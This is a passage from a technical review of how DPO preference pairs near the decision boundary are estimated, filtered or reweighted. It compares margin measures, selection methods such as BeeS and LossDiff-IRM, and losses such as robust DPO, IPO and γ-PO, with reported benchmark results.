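DPO's weights suggest one way close pairs could do harm. Suppose the model has learned 80% of the pairs, which now have a weight of 0.05 each, while the other 20% are stuck at 0.6. The unlearned pairs then carry three quarters of the total weight. Late in training, the model would mostly be adjusting to pairs it can't fit, at the expense of what it has already learned. A larger model would have fewer such pairs. Pairs the model confidently gets wrong would contribute more than undecided pairs because they have higher weights.

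A lack of capacity does not explain some of the evidence. Razin and colleagues produced displacement with a single prompt and one-word answers, which an 8-billion-parameter model can learn. In the experiments with flipped labels, Liang and colleagues found that DPO's losses on flipped and unflipped pairs grew closer together as training went on, so the model evidently fit many of the wrong labels. Its win rates were generally lower after the second and third epochs than after the first, so the harm in this case probably came from learning the difficult pairs rather than from failing to learn them.

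Training for longer on difficult pairs with carefully checked labels would help tell these possibilities apart. If capacity is the limit, the training loss on those pairs should level off at a high value, and a larger model should reach a lower one. If the loss keeps falling and the model improves, the pairs were only slow to learn. If the loss falls while the model gets worse, neither capacity nor wrong labels can be the cause, and displacement becomes a more likely explanation.

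## How is closeness to the boundary estimated, and do the estimates agree?

Preference datasets rarely record $q$, and $p$ changes with every training step. Filtering out close pairs therefore requires a substitute that is practical to compute for tens of thousands of pairs. Several substitutes are in use, and they often select different pairs.

### Six measures of closeness

| Measure | Formula | Cost | What it estimates |
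|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in judge ratings | $s_w - s_l$ | A strong model rates every response | One judge's view of the difference in quality |
| Outside reward margin | $r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)$ | Two passes through a reward model | $q$, after applying the sigmoid, if the reward model is calibrated |
| Implicit margin | $\beta\,[\ell(y_w)-\ell(y_l)]$ | A DPO run, then two passes each through the trained and reference models | $p$ for the model that was trained |
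| Reference margin | $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$, often per token | Two passes through the reference model | Which response the model is more likely to write |
| Ensemble disagreement | Standard deviation of $p_1,\dots,p_K$ | Training and running $K$ models | How uncertain the estimated preference is |
| Repeated human labels | $k/n$, for $k$ of $n$ votes | $n$ annotators per pair | $q$ |

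The same rating gap can correspond to different preference probabilities. Annotators might all prefer the same one of two factual answers rated one point apart, but split evenly over two poems with the same gap. Reward margins can be converted into probabilities with the Bradley-Terry model, but only if the reward model's confidence matches how often people agree with it. Gao and colleagues' validation loss is a form of the implicit margin, averaged over held-out models. Guo and colleagues' preference variance describes a prompt rather than a pair.

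The reference margin estimates neither $p$ nor $q$. DPO subtracts the reference log-probabilities, so every pair starts at $p = 0.5$ whatever its reference margin. SimPO has no reference model, so the starting model's per-token margin, multiplied by $\beta$ and reduced by a constant, does determine the initial $p$.

Low ensemble disagreement is easy to misread as a sign that a pair is far from the boundary. If five models all give a pair a probability of 0.5, their disagreement is zero even though the pair is exactly on the boundary for each of them, so a filter that removes pairs with high disagreement would keep it. Models trained on the same labels can also agree because they have learned the same mistake.

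Repeated labels estimate $q$ directly, but with few annotators the estimate is rough. When $q$ is one half, four annotators will be unanimous one time in eight, and reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes 100 annotators.

### Outside and implicit margins rarely match

In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) compared several of these measures on the same pairs. They took the outside margins from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. For the implicit margins, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model with DPO on 2,000 randomly chosen pairs, then measured how far each response's log-probability had moved.

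On UltraFeedback, implicit and outside margins were only weakly correlated. Some pairs with wide positive implicit margins had strongly negative outside margins, and the reverse also occurred. Implicit margins from Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters were strongly correlated with each other. The paper plots both relationships but gives no correlation coefficients. The pattern was the same on other datasets.

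The implicit margin is therefore not just noise, since noise would not recur in a model of a different size. Both Llama models must have learned something that the Skywork model doesn't measure. It could be a real preference in the dataset or a superficial habit of its labellers, such as favouring long answers. We can't determine which from agreement between two closely related models.

Estimates from different reward models can also disagree. In iterative DPO, the model being trained writes several responses to each prompt, and developers often pair the responses that a reward model scores highest and lowest. Deng and colleagues found that many of these pairs, chosen for their wide margins, were close according to another reward model with a similar benchmark score.

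### Shrinkage and inflation

Deng and colleagues recommend training on pairs with wide margins because of how noise affects the labels. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of features. A pair then has a true margin $\mu$, but the labeller judges it with some error $\zeta$, so the recorded preference has probability $\sigma(\mu+\zeta)$. The training data don't include $\zeta$, so the model can only fit the average of these probabilities.

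For a positive margin, the sigmoid flattens as the margin grows, so an error that reduces the margin lowers the probability more than an equal error in the other direction raises it. Suppose the true margin is 2 and the error is either +2 or −2, with equal chance. The probability is then either 0.98 or 0.50. The average is 0.74, which corresponds to a margin of only 1.05. The errors therefore shrink the learned margin, and the weights that produce it, towards zero. If the errors were infinitely large, the labels would be random and the best weights would be zero.

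Selecting pairs by their observed margin, $\mu+\zeta$, has the opposite effect. Fewer of the selected pairs have reversed labels, and more have errors that pointed towards the recorded label, so the preferences look stronger than they are and the learned weights grow. Deng and colleagues call this inflation and expect it to offset the shrinkage.

The argument does not ensure that the two effects are equal. If some set of weights ranks every selected pair correctly, making those weights larger always lowers the loss, so regularisation or early stopping is also called for. Correcting shrinkage might not require filtering. In DPO's exact solution, halving every reward has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, so if all the rewards shrink by the same factor, a lower $\beta$ would correct it without discarding any data. The argument also concerns errors in the labels, not curvature or unstable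 updates.

### Combining two sources

Because the margins disagree, Deng and colleagues combine them in a method called BeeS (Bayesian Aggregation for Preference data Selection). It cuts each margin off at a lower limit $L$ and an upper limit $U$, then rescales it to a number $P_i$ between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that the label is right. With $K$ sources, the combined probability is

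$$P=\frac{\prod_{i=1}^{K} P_i}{\prod_{i=1}^{K} P_i+\prod_{i=1}^{K}(1-P_i)}.$$

This is the same as multiplying the odds. If one source gives a probability of 0.8 and another gives 0.4, the odds are 4 to 1 and 2 to 3, and their product is 8 to 3, a probability of 0.73.

The formula only partly meets the stated aim of demoting a pair if any one source gives it a low margin. In the example, the low-margin source lowers the result from 0.80 to 0.73. But two sources that each give 0.6 combine to only 0.69, so a pair that is probably mislabelled according to one source outranks a pair that both sources mildly support. Ranking pairs by their lowest $P_i$ would reverse that order and fit the aim better.

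The rescaling makes the method somewhat stricter. BeeS sets $L$ to −2 and places $U$ near the top of the observed margins. If $U$ is 6, a margin of zero becomes a probability of 0.25 and counts against the pair. But a pair with margins of 5 and 0 still scores 0.70, while a pair with two margins of 2.5 scores 0.62. A single source can rule out a pair only if its margin is −2 or lower, which makes its $P_i$ zero.

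The formula also assumes that the sources make independent errors. Combining the implicit margins of the 1- and 3-billion-parameter models would break this assumption badly, because it would count much the same evidence twice.

### Results for BeeS

Deng and colleagues first trained the 3-billion-parameter model on 2,000 pairs selected in different ways. "Near zero" means a random sample of pairs with margins between −1 and 1. The table gives win rates in per cent, with GPT-4 as the judge:

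| Pairs used for training | TL;DR | Helpful and harmless | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Outside margin, widest | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| Outside margin, near zero | 42.0 | 76.5 | 73.3 |
| Outside margin, most negative | 22.0 | 69.8 | 25.8 |
| Implicit margin, widest | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| Implicit margin, near zero | 43.0 | 81.3 | 77.1 |
| Implicit margin, most negative | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
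| BeeS | 83.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| All pairs | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

This is one of the more direct tests of whether close pairs make worse models, because it compares equal numbers of close and random pairs. The implicit margins also come from a lightly trained version of the same model. They leave out $\beta$, so at $\beta = 0.1$ a margin between −1 and 1 puts $p$ between 0.475 and 0.525. Models trained on pairs in this range scored 3 to 6 points lower than models trained on random pairs, and the gap was 4 to 10 points for pairs with outside margins near zero. Each figure comes from a single run, and the standard error for TL;DR is about 2.5 points, but close pairs gave lower scores than random pairs in all six comparisons.

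The most negative pairs did far more damage, costing between 14 and 57 points. Yet the training loss fell about as quickly on them as on the widest-margin pairs, and it was the near-zero pairs on which it stayed high. The model had no trouble learning the most negative pairs. What it learned made it worse. (In a mixed dataset, such pairs might be harder to learn, because the other pairs would pull against them.)

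Deng and colleagues then selected 6,000 pairs, about a tenth of each dataset, to train Llama 3 8B. The next table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Base is a fine-tuned version of the pre-trained model, and Instruct is Meta's chat version. Llama-UltraFeedback uses UltraFeedback's prompts with responses written by the Instruct model.

| Pairs used for training | Base, UltraFeedback | Instruct, UltraFeedback | Base, Llama-UltraFeedback | Instruct, Llama-UltraFeedback |
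|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tenth | 12.3 | 22.7 | 11.6 | 31.5 |
| Widest outside margins | 16.6 | 26.3 | 21.1 | 35.1 |
| Widest implicit margins | 19.3 | 29.7 | 18.9 | 33.7 |
| BeeS | 19.5 | 30.0 | 21.7 | 36.4 |
| All pairs | 17.3 | 28.6 | 19.9 | 32.3 |

BeeS beat the full dataset by 1.4 to 4.1 points here, and by about 4 points in raw win rate. It also beat a random tenth of the data by 5 to 10 points, so the gain did not come from using less data alone. Most of the gain came from choosing wide margins of some kind, since BeeS beat the better of the two single margins by only 0.2 to 1.3 points, which could be chance. The implicit margin was better on UltraFeedback and the outside margin was better on Llama-UltraFeedback, so the practical advantage of BeeS is that nobody has to know in advance which margin will work.

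Training on a tenth of the data, selected by BeeS, also worked for models from other families. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the length-controlled win rate was 46.2% with BeeS and 39.7% with all the data. For Qwen 2.5 14B, both length-controlled win rates were about 50%, though the raw win rate was 3 points higher with BeeS.

Removing close pairs does not seem to guarantee a stable run. When Deng and colleagues lowered $\beta$ to 0.01 and trained for two epochs on 6,000 pairs chosen for their wide margins, the models sometimes produced repeated or chaotic text, and their win rates fell by more than 10 points. In the Mistral run, the log-probability of the chosen responses fell from −400 to −1,400 and that of the rejected ones from −600 to −4,600. Those figures imply an average margin of 30, which is very far from the boundary. A slightly lower learning rate, or stopping after one epoch, prevented the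 breakdown.

### When a small margin is a reason to keep a pair

BeeS favours wide implicit margins, but other researchers recommend narrow ones. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, point out that earlier advice was to choose pairs with large outside margins or small implicit margins. These rules often conflict, because many pairs have two large margins or two small ones. They propose a score called alignment potential:

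$$M_{AP}=|m_{\text{out}}|-|m|,$$

where $m_{\text{out}}$ is the outside margin and $m$ is the implicit margin of the model in training. In theory, a model that has fully learned the outside reward has implicit margins equal to the outside ones, so the difference measures how much it still has to learn. The score is highest when the reward model sees a clear winner and the model in training is undecided. If the reward model is right, these are pairs with $q$ far from one half and $p$ close to it. A filter that discards pairs near the model's boundary would remove the very pairs that this score ranks highest.

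The absolute values guard against wrong labels. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the reward model rated an incorrect answer 6.2 above the correct one, while the language model rated the correct one 5.5 higher. Without absolute values, the pair would score 11.7, nearly seven times the average. With them, it scores 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. However, a pair also gets a low score when the language model is confidently wrong, even if the label is right and the model needs correcting.

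Huang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the 40% of pairs with the highest scores. This gave better results than selecting pairs by either margin alone or training on a random 40%. The score requires a model that has already moved away from its reference, because all implicit margins are zero at the start of standard DPO and the score reduces to the outside margin.

BeeS treats a wide implicit margin from a small model as further evidence that the label is right, while alignment potential treats a narrow implicit margin from the model in training as a sign that it can still learn from the pair. The results of Deng and colleagues don't show which use is better, because their near-zero group included pairs with doubtful labels. Alignment potential would mostly exclude those pairs, since their outside margins tend to be small.

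### A pair's worth depends on the model

The measures above try to predict which pairs will help. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, estimate this more directly with an influence function, which approximates how much one training step on a pair would lower the loss on a separate validation set. For DPO, it is the inner product of two gradients:

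$$\text{IF}(d)=(1-p_d)\,\nabla m_d\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i)\,\nabla m_i,$$

where $d$ is the training pair and the sum runs over the $N$ validation pairs. A positive value means that the pair pushes the model in the direction the validation pairs favour. The pair's own confidence enters only through $1-p_d$, which is never negative. A pair on the boundary can therefore be helpful, harmful or irrelevant, depending on the direction of $\nabla m_d$.

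Zhang and colleagues divided 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs into thirds by influence and continued training two small models on each third. On the lowest third, the loss on test pairs rose and the average test margin fell below zero. On the highest third, the test loss fell at first and then rose while the average margin kept growing, which they interpret as overfitting to a narrow set of preferences. The middle third gave the steadiest improvement, which they attribute to noise in the validation labels making both extremes unreliable.

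Computing influence exactly for these 5,000 pairs, with a model of about a billion parameters, took ten hours on one H100 processor. An approximation called LossDiff-IRM took five minutes, not counting the time to train the two models it needs. It keeps pairs that fall in the middle range of both the implicit margin and the difference between a pair's loss under the current model and its loss under a copy trained on the validation set.

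Zhang and colleagues then compared LossDiff-IRM with other ways of selecting pairs. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval's prompts against each model's own starting point:

| Selection | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 78.4% | 63.9% |
| Random 64% | 75.9% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4 scores | 81.1% | 63.8% |
| Outside reward model | 83.8% | 69.4% |
| Alignment potential | 80.9% | 71.1% |
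| LossDiff-IRM | 87.1% | 71.5% |

Filtering by GPT-4's scores helped Llama but not Qwen, although both trained on the same dataset. Zhang and colleagues also report that the pairs selected for two models overlap more when the models come from the same family. They conclude that the quality of preference data depends on the model, and that a pair can help one model and harm another.

Part of a pair's value must be shared between models, because BeeS chose pairs with a small Llama model and still improved Mistral and Qwen models. A wrong label, for example, is probably bad for every model. A Llama model trained only on the pairs that LossDiff-IRM rejected still beat its starting point in 61% of comparisons, so those pairs had some value too.

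### Filters that use likelihood alone

The filters that need the least compute use only the reference model. In *Clear Preferences Leave Traces*, Diwan, Ergen and colleagues (2025) compute each response's average log-probability per token and keep a pair if the two averages differ by at least $\delta$, in either direction. On UltraFeedback, higher values of $\delta$ selected pairs with larger gaps in GPT-4's ratings. The reference model often gave the higher probability to the worse response, so the size of the difference was more informative than its sign.

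With this filter, scores on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of ten, rose slightly. Llama 3 8B went from 7.40 with all the data to 7.80 with the 31% of pairs above $\delta = 2$. Mistral 7B did best at $\delta = 0.5$, rising from 6.96 to 7.13, and gained almost nothing at higher thresholds. Diwan and colleagues did not train on random subsets of the same size for comparison. When they raised $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.1, the improvement shrank for one Llama model and vanished for the other.

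In the 3-billion-parameter experiments described above, Deng and colleagues also tested a related measure, the gap in how unlikely the two responses are under the model. By this measure, pairs with a gap near zero did better than those at either extreme on UltraFeedback, with a win rate of 83.6% compared with 72.1% and 54.5% for the two ends of the range. The pattern was the same on the helpful and harmless data, but not on TL;DR. Deng and colleagues took only the most extreme 2,000 pairs, whereas Diwan and colleagues kept between a fifth and 70% of the dataset, so moderate likelihood gaps may be useful even if extreme ones are not.

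Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trim both tails for this reason in *P²-DPO*. They train models that process images and text on pairs the models generate themselves, and keep only pairs whose reference margins fall in the central 95%, from −0.174 to 0.208, so pairs near zero stay in. The margins are evidently per token, since their mean matches the difference in average perplexity. This rule and a loose limit on perplexity together removed 287 of 5,733 pairs.

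To check the filter, the same team had another language model compare each pair with answers that human annotators had marked as good or bad. It judged 82% of the removed pairs invalid, compared with 5% of those the filter kept. A pair was invalid if the supposedly better response scored below the other one or got the lowest possible score. By this measure, the unreliable pairs were at the extremes, and those in the middle were mostly sound. The team did not train a model without the filter, so the filter's effect on the finished model is unknown.

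### Near-ties in developers' recipes

Some developers drop near-ties before training. Meta's 2024 technical report on Llama 3 says that annotators rated the strength of each preference on a four-level scale, from "marginally better" to "significantly better". Meta used only pairs rated in the top two levels for reward modelling and DPO. This rule sets a minimum margin using one annotator's stated strength of preference, which may not match how widely others share that preference.

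Other recipes avoid close pairs when constructing the data, for example by pairing the best of several responses with the worst, although some close pairs remain. Deng and colleagues got further gains by keeping only 5,000 of the 20,000 pairs generated in each round of iterative DPO. After three rounds, the Instruct model's length-controlled win rate was 48.5%, compared with 44.5% without filtering.

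Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) had an easier task in *DharmaOCR*. Their models transcribe scanned documents and sometimes get stuck repeating the same text. The rejected responses were these runaway transcriptions, so $q$ should be near 1 for almost every pair, and there is no need to estimate a margin. DPO reduced the share of runaway outputs by up to 87.6%.

### How filters go wrong

An overconfident reward model makes close pairs look clear. The strong reward model described in the first section averaged 0.76 on pairs that most annotators called a tie, so a filter that discards pairs below 0.7 would keep a tie with that average score. Discarding a fixed percentage of pairs would work if the model were equally overconfident everywhere, because its ranking of pairs would still be right. But its errors can differ between datasets. In the experiments with 2,000 pairs, selecting the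 pairs with the widest Skywork margins beat random selection by 20 points on TL;DR and lost to it by 2 points on the helpful and harmless data.

Length can distort any margin based on log-probabilities. In the necklace example, the total reference margin is −340, which strongly favours the short answer. The average log-probability per word is −1.15 for the long answer and −1.32 for the short one, a margin of +0.17 that slightly favours the long answer. The pair is therefore far from the boundary when measured by the total, but close to it when measured by the average.

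Response length also affects implicit margins. Suppose training has opened a gap of 0.02 per token between the log-ratios of the two responses. At $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is 0.8 if both responses have 400 tokens and only 0.1 if they have 50. A minimum margin of 0.5 would keep the long pair and discard the short one, although the per-token gap is the same for both.

A fixed threshold that suits one dataset may be useless for another. All the reference margins in the P²-DPO data lay between −0.29 and 0.40, so the lowest threshold that Diwan and colleagues tested, 0.5, would have discarded every pair. Percentile cut-offs adapt to the scale of the margins, but they always remove the same share of pairs, even from a dataset that has no problems.

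Thresholds also go out of date during training. Wu and colleagues saw SAGE's rankings drift between checkpoints, and the implicit margin can stop correlating with influence. In one of the small Llama models that Zhang and colleagues studied, that correlation was as high as 0.67 early in training but had dropped to 0.06 by the fifth epoch.

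## What can be done with close pairs besides discarding them?

Developers can also keep close pairs and change how the model learns from them. MixDPO uses supervised training for the closest pairs, some curricula introduce ambiguous pairs late in training, and Liang and colleagues use a loss that gives undecided pairs the most weight. Several other methods change the slope or curvature of the loss at a margin of zero. Their results help test the curvature explanation, because if high curvature at the boundary is harmful, losses with higher curvature there should train worse models.

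In the table, $L(m)=-\log\sigma(m)$ is the DPO loss and $\varepsilon$ is the assumed share of wrong labels. The squared loss is scaled to have the same slope as DPO at the boundary.

| Method | Loss on one pair | Slope size at $m=0$ | Curvature at $m=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $L(m)$ | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Label smoothing | $(1-\varepsilon)L(m)+\varepsilon L(-m)$ | $0.5-\varepsilon$ | 0.25 |
| Robust DPO | $[(1-\varepsilon)L(m)-\varepsilon L(-m)]/(1-2\varepsilon)$ | $0.5/(1-2\varepsilon)$ | 0.25 |
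| IPO (squared loss) | $\frac12(m-\frac12)^2$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Target margin of 1 | $L(m-1)$ | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Tied pair, Rao-Kupper model | $-\log P(\text{tie})$ | 0 | 0.375 |
| Tied pair, Davidson model | $-\log P(\text{tie})$ | 0 | 0.125 |

### Allowing for wrong labels

Label smoothing treats every recorded label as if it had a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong. The derivative of the loss with respect to the margin $m$ becomes $p-(1-\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the size of this derivative for a boundary pair falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The derivative reaches zero at $p=0.9$, and above that point training reduces the margin. The curvature remains $p(1-p)$ because $L(m)$ and $L(-m)$ have the same second derivative.

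Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, point out that smoothing biases the loss when labels flip at random, because the average smoothed loss differs from the DPO loss on the correct labels. Their robust DPO removes this bias by subtracting the opposite label's loss instead of adding it. A label is correct with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and then contributes $(1-\varepsilon)L(m)-\varepsilon L(-m)$. It is flipped with probability $\varepsilon$ and then contributes $(1-\varepsilon)L(-m)-\varepsilon L(m)$. In the average, the $L(-m)$ terms cancel and $L(m)$ is multiplied by $(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2=1-2\varepsilon$. Dividing by $1-2\varepsilon$ gives exactly the DPO loss on the correct labels.

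That division makes the updates noisier. For a fixed pair, the gradients from the correct and the flipped label differ by $\nabla m$ under DPO, by $(1-2\varepsilon)\nabla m$ under label smoothing and by $\nabla m/(1-2\varepsilon)$ under robust DPO. The variance from random flips under robust DPO is therefore

$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}\,\lVert\nabla m\rVert^2.$$

With 20% of labels flipped, the standard deviation of the gradient is 0.40 for DPO, 0.24 for smoothing and 0.67 for robust DPO, in units of $\lVert\nabla m\rVert$. With 40% flipped, it is 0.49, 0.10 and 2.45.

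Chowdhury and colleagues argue that the variance stays bounded, but they calculate it for the value of the loss and leave out the division by $1-2\varepsilon$. Their expression simplifies to $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)m^2$, which is zero at the boundary because a pair there has the same loss under either label. The two labels still push the model in opposite directions, so bounding the variance of the loss does not bound the noise in the model's updates.

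Robust DPO's extra noise comes with a stronger signal. At a margin of zero with 20% of labels flipped, the average gradient with respect to the margin has magnitude 0.30 for DPO, 0.18 for smoothing and 0.50 for robust DPO. Dividing each by its standard deviation gives 0.75 for all three, because the losses differ only in gradient scale at that margin. Every margin is zero at the first step of standard DPO, so all three losses give the same gradient direction there, and Adam largely cancels the difference in scale.

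Smoothing and robust DPO differ once pairs have left the boundary. Smoothing stops widening a pair's margin when $p$ reaches $1-\varepsilon$, whereas robust DPO never stops. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the slope of robust DPO is still 0.33 when the model gives the recorded label a probability close to 1. Any advantage of one loss over another must therefore come from its effect on pairs whose margin is not close to zero.

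Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error of robust DPO is at most proportional to $\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{d/n}$, for $n$ pairs and a log-linear model with $d$ parameters. By this bound, 20% flipped labels require 2.8 times as many pairs as clean labels, and 40% require 25 times as many. The proof assumes that the flip rate $\varepsilon$ is known, but in practice they tune it. In their experiments on film-review sentiment and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, DPO's performance dropped when many labels were flipped, and robust DPO held up better than both DPO and label smoothing. Robust DPO's tolerance of wrong labels can explain this result, but lower curvature can't, since all three losses have the same curvature at every margin.

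*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) also targets flipped labels, using a method called Dr. DPO that changes how much each pair counts in training. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) proves that under Dr. DPO, a flipped pair's influence does not fade to zero even as the model becomes more certain that the label is wrong. Such pairs are far from the model's decision boundary.

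### The same curvature everywhere

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) addresses preferences that look certain. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) explains that a dataset with few labels per pair can make a preference look unanimous when $q$ is only 0.8. The DPO loss on such a pair keeps falling as the margin grows, so the best fit drives the rejected response's probability to zero for any value of $\beta$.

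IPO instead gives the margin a finite target by minimising $[\ell(y_w)-\ell(y_l)-\frac{1}{2\beta}]^2$, which is proportional to $(m-\frac12)^2$. A pair's margin therefore settles at $q-\frac12$, which is 0.5 for a unanimous pair and zero for an evenly split one.

When the squared loss is scaled to match DPO's gradient at the boundary, its curvature is 1 everywhere, four times DPO's maximum. But random labels add no more gradient noise than they do in DPO. The recorded label gives a gradient of $(m-\frac12)\nabla m$ and the opposite label gives $(m+\frac12)\nabla m$. These differ by $\nabla m$, as in DPO, so the variance is again $q(1-q)\lVert\nabla m\rVert^2$.

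The evidence on IPO's performance is mixed. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu et al., 2025) compared it with DPO on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. IPO's average score on three benchmarks was 5.5 to 8.1 points lower than DPO's for three of the models and level for the fourth. Higher curvature could be responsible, but so could the low target, which stops IPO from learning strong preferences. IPO did better on another measure: Mouiche and Bahi found that the likelihood of chosen responses fell by only 1.0 log units under IPO, compared with 11.9 under DPO.

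### Target margins and γ-PO

Adding a target margin $\gamma$ changes the loss to $-\log\sigma(m-\gamma)$, which moves the peak curvature from $m=0$ to $m=\gamma$. When $\gamma$ is positive, a pair at $m=0$ has a steeper gradient and lower curvature than it would without the target, as the table shows for $\gamma=1$. SimPO uses the same target for every pair.

Sun and colleagues propose γ-PO, which gives each pair its own target margin. They consider pairs with small margins ambiguous and want the model to learn less from them. At each step, the method takes 256 recent margins and divides a fixed total target among them, minimising the loss plus a penalty for departing from equal shares. Lowering a target reduces the loss most for pairs with small margins, so those pairs get the smallest targets.

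The margins are signed, so the smallest targets go to pairs that the model ranks opposite to their labels. Pairs with margins near zero get intermediate targets.

For a close pair, a smaller target increases the curvature of the loss. With Qwen2.5 7B, the targets started at about 3 and ranged from about 1.5 to 5. Cutting the target of a zero-margin pair from 3 to 1.5 lowers the slope from 0.95 to 0.82 but raises the curvature from 0.05 to 0.15. If boundary curvature were the main danger, this change should make training worse.

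The table gives the average of the two AlpacaEval 2 win rates and the Arena-Hard win rate, in per cent:

| Model | DPO | DPO with smoothing | DPO with γ-PO | SimPO | SimPO with smoothing | SimPO with γ-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 40.7 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 44.1 | 45.0 | 47.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 19.9 | 20.7 | 21.0 | 26.9 | 27.1 | 29.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 64.6 | 64.4 | 67.6 | 63.6 | 64.9 | 66.6 |
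| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5 | 44.2 | 45.7 | 40.2 | 44.0 | 46.0 |

(Sun and colleagues call the smoothing baseline robust DPO, but the formula they give is plain label smoothing, so the table says nothing about Chowdhury and colleagues' loss.)

γ-PO improved every average. When added to DPO, though, label smoothing achieved most or all of the same gain on three of the four models, and smoothing treats close and distant pairs alike. Much of the benefit may come from softening the labels in general.

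Sun and colleagues argue that γ-PO is a form of label smoothing, applied more strongly to ambiguous pairs. Their derivation assumes that the change in a pair's target is much smaller than its margin, an assumption that fails when the margin is near zero. Their formula also gives a negative amount of smoothing for a pair with a positive margin and a reduced target.

The Mistral result is harder to explain. Its targets ranged only from about 0.23 to 0.28, which can change the gradient from a zero-margin pair by about 2%. The 2.1-point gain over SimPO seems large for such a small adjustment, and chance or hyperparameter tuning may have contributed.

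A test with flipped labels doesn't clearly support a noise explanation either. On Mistral, γ-PO's advantage over SimPO was 2.1 points with the original labels, 1.4 with 10% flipped and 1.6 with 20% flipped. If the method worked mainly by resisting wrong labels, its advantage should have grown. Label smoothing's advantage did grow, from 0.2 points to 1.0 at both flip rates.

### Penalising disagreement between reward models

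Houliston and colleagues use uncertainty about the two responses' rewards instead of the margin. They trained five small reward models on different 90% samples of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and used the ensemble to estimate an uncertainty $u$ for each response. They then compared three ways of building it into the DPO loss:

- The addition scheme adds $u_w-u_l$ to the margin. An uncertain chosen response weakens the update, but two equally uncertain responses cancel out and leave plain DPO.
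- The absolute scheme adds $u_w+u_l$, so nothing cancels. If the sum is 1, the slope at a zero margin falls from 0.5 to 0.27 and the curvature from 0.25 to 0.20.
- The multiplication scheme multiplies each response's implicit reward by $e^{u/\tau}$, where $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Houliston and colleagues describe the penalties as weakening updates on uncertain pairs, but the multiplication scheme at first does the opposite. If both responses have a factor of 1.3, the effect is the same as raising $\beta$ by 30% for that pair. When training starts, this makes the gradient 30% larger and the part of the curvature that peaks at the boundary 69% larger. The restraint comes later, because the scaled margin grows faster and the weight falls sooner. At $\beta=0.6$, the value they used, a pair with $q=0.9$ settles at a gap of 2.8 between the two log-ratios instead of 3.7. (One summary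 table in the paper gives the exponent a minus sign, but the derivation and the rule for setting $\tau$ both use a plus.)

The schemes were tested on GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters), with the reward-model ensemble scoring its answers. The table gives average rewards on 500 test prompts and on the 50 prompts with the most uncertain responses. The percentages are penalty strengths.

| Training | All prompts | 50 most uncertain |
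|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | −0.026 | −0.253 |
| DPO | −0.001 | −0.271 |
| Addition, 30% | 0.021 | −0.292 |
| Multiplication, 30% | 0.099 | −0.083 |
| Absolute, 30% | 0.042 | −0.349 |

The multiplication scheme performed best, even though it starts with larger gradients and higher curvature on uncertain pairs. The absolute scheme, which weakens updates on those pairs from the start, scored below DPO on the most uncertain prompts at all three strengths tested. These results suggest that limiting how far the model eventually moves on uncertain pairs helps more than shrinking its first updates.

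The evidence is still weak, because the same ensemble provided the uncertainty estimates and graded the answers, and its members ranked only 67% of test pairs correctly on average. Ensemble disagreement also doesn't measure closeness to the boundary, so the method doesn't specifically target close pairs.

### Methods from 2026 with other targets

Newer methods often deal with other problems. *RE-PO*, from 2026, starts from unreliable labels, which it attributes to annotators' mistakes, inconsistent instructions and careless or hostile feedback. Mouiche and Bahi's Gradient-Gated DPO weakens the push against very improbable rejected responses by multiplying their log-ratios by a gate,

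$$g=\sigma\big(50\,(s-0.1)\big),$$

where $s$ is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. The gate is 0.99 at $s=0.2$, 0.5 at $s=0.1$ and 0.08 at $s=0.05$. It does not depend on the margin.

At the start of training, gating leaves the pair's weight at 0.5 and weakens only the push against the rejected response. Later, it keeps the margin used in the loss small. Suppose the chosen response's log-ratio is 0, the rejected one's is −20 and $\beta$ is 0.1. DPO then gives a margin of 2, a weight of 0.12 and a curvature of 0.10. A gate of 0.1 reduces the margin in the loss to 0.2, which raises the weight to 0.45 and the curvature to 0.25. Gating therefore keeps such a pair near the point of highest curvature, where the chosen response still gets a strong push.

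Despite this, chosen responses became more likely in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. Plain DPO had made them much less likely in some combinations, but caused almost no fall for LLaMA 7B on Anthropic's data. Mouiche and Bahi also note that the damage they target can occur without an unusually large gradient, so clipping would not reliably prevent it.

There is less evidence about answer quality. Two language-model judges preferred the gated models in all 32 comparisons, with win rates of 52% to 69%, but the comparisons used only 30 prompts.

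### Letting annotators call a tie

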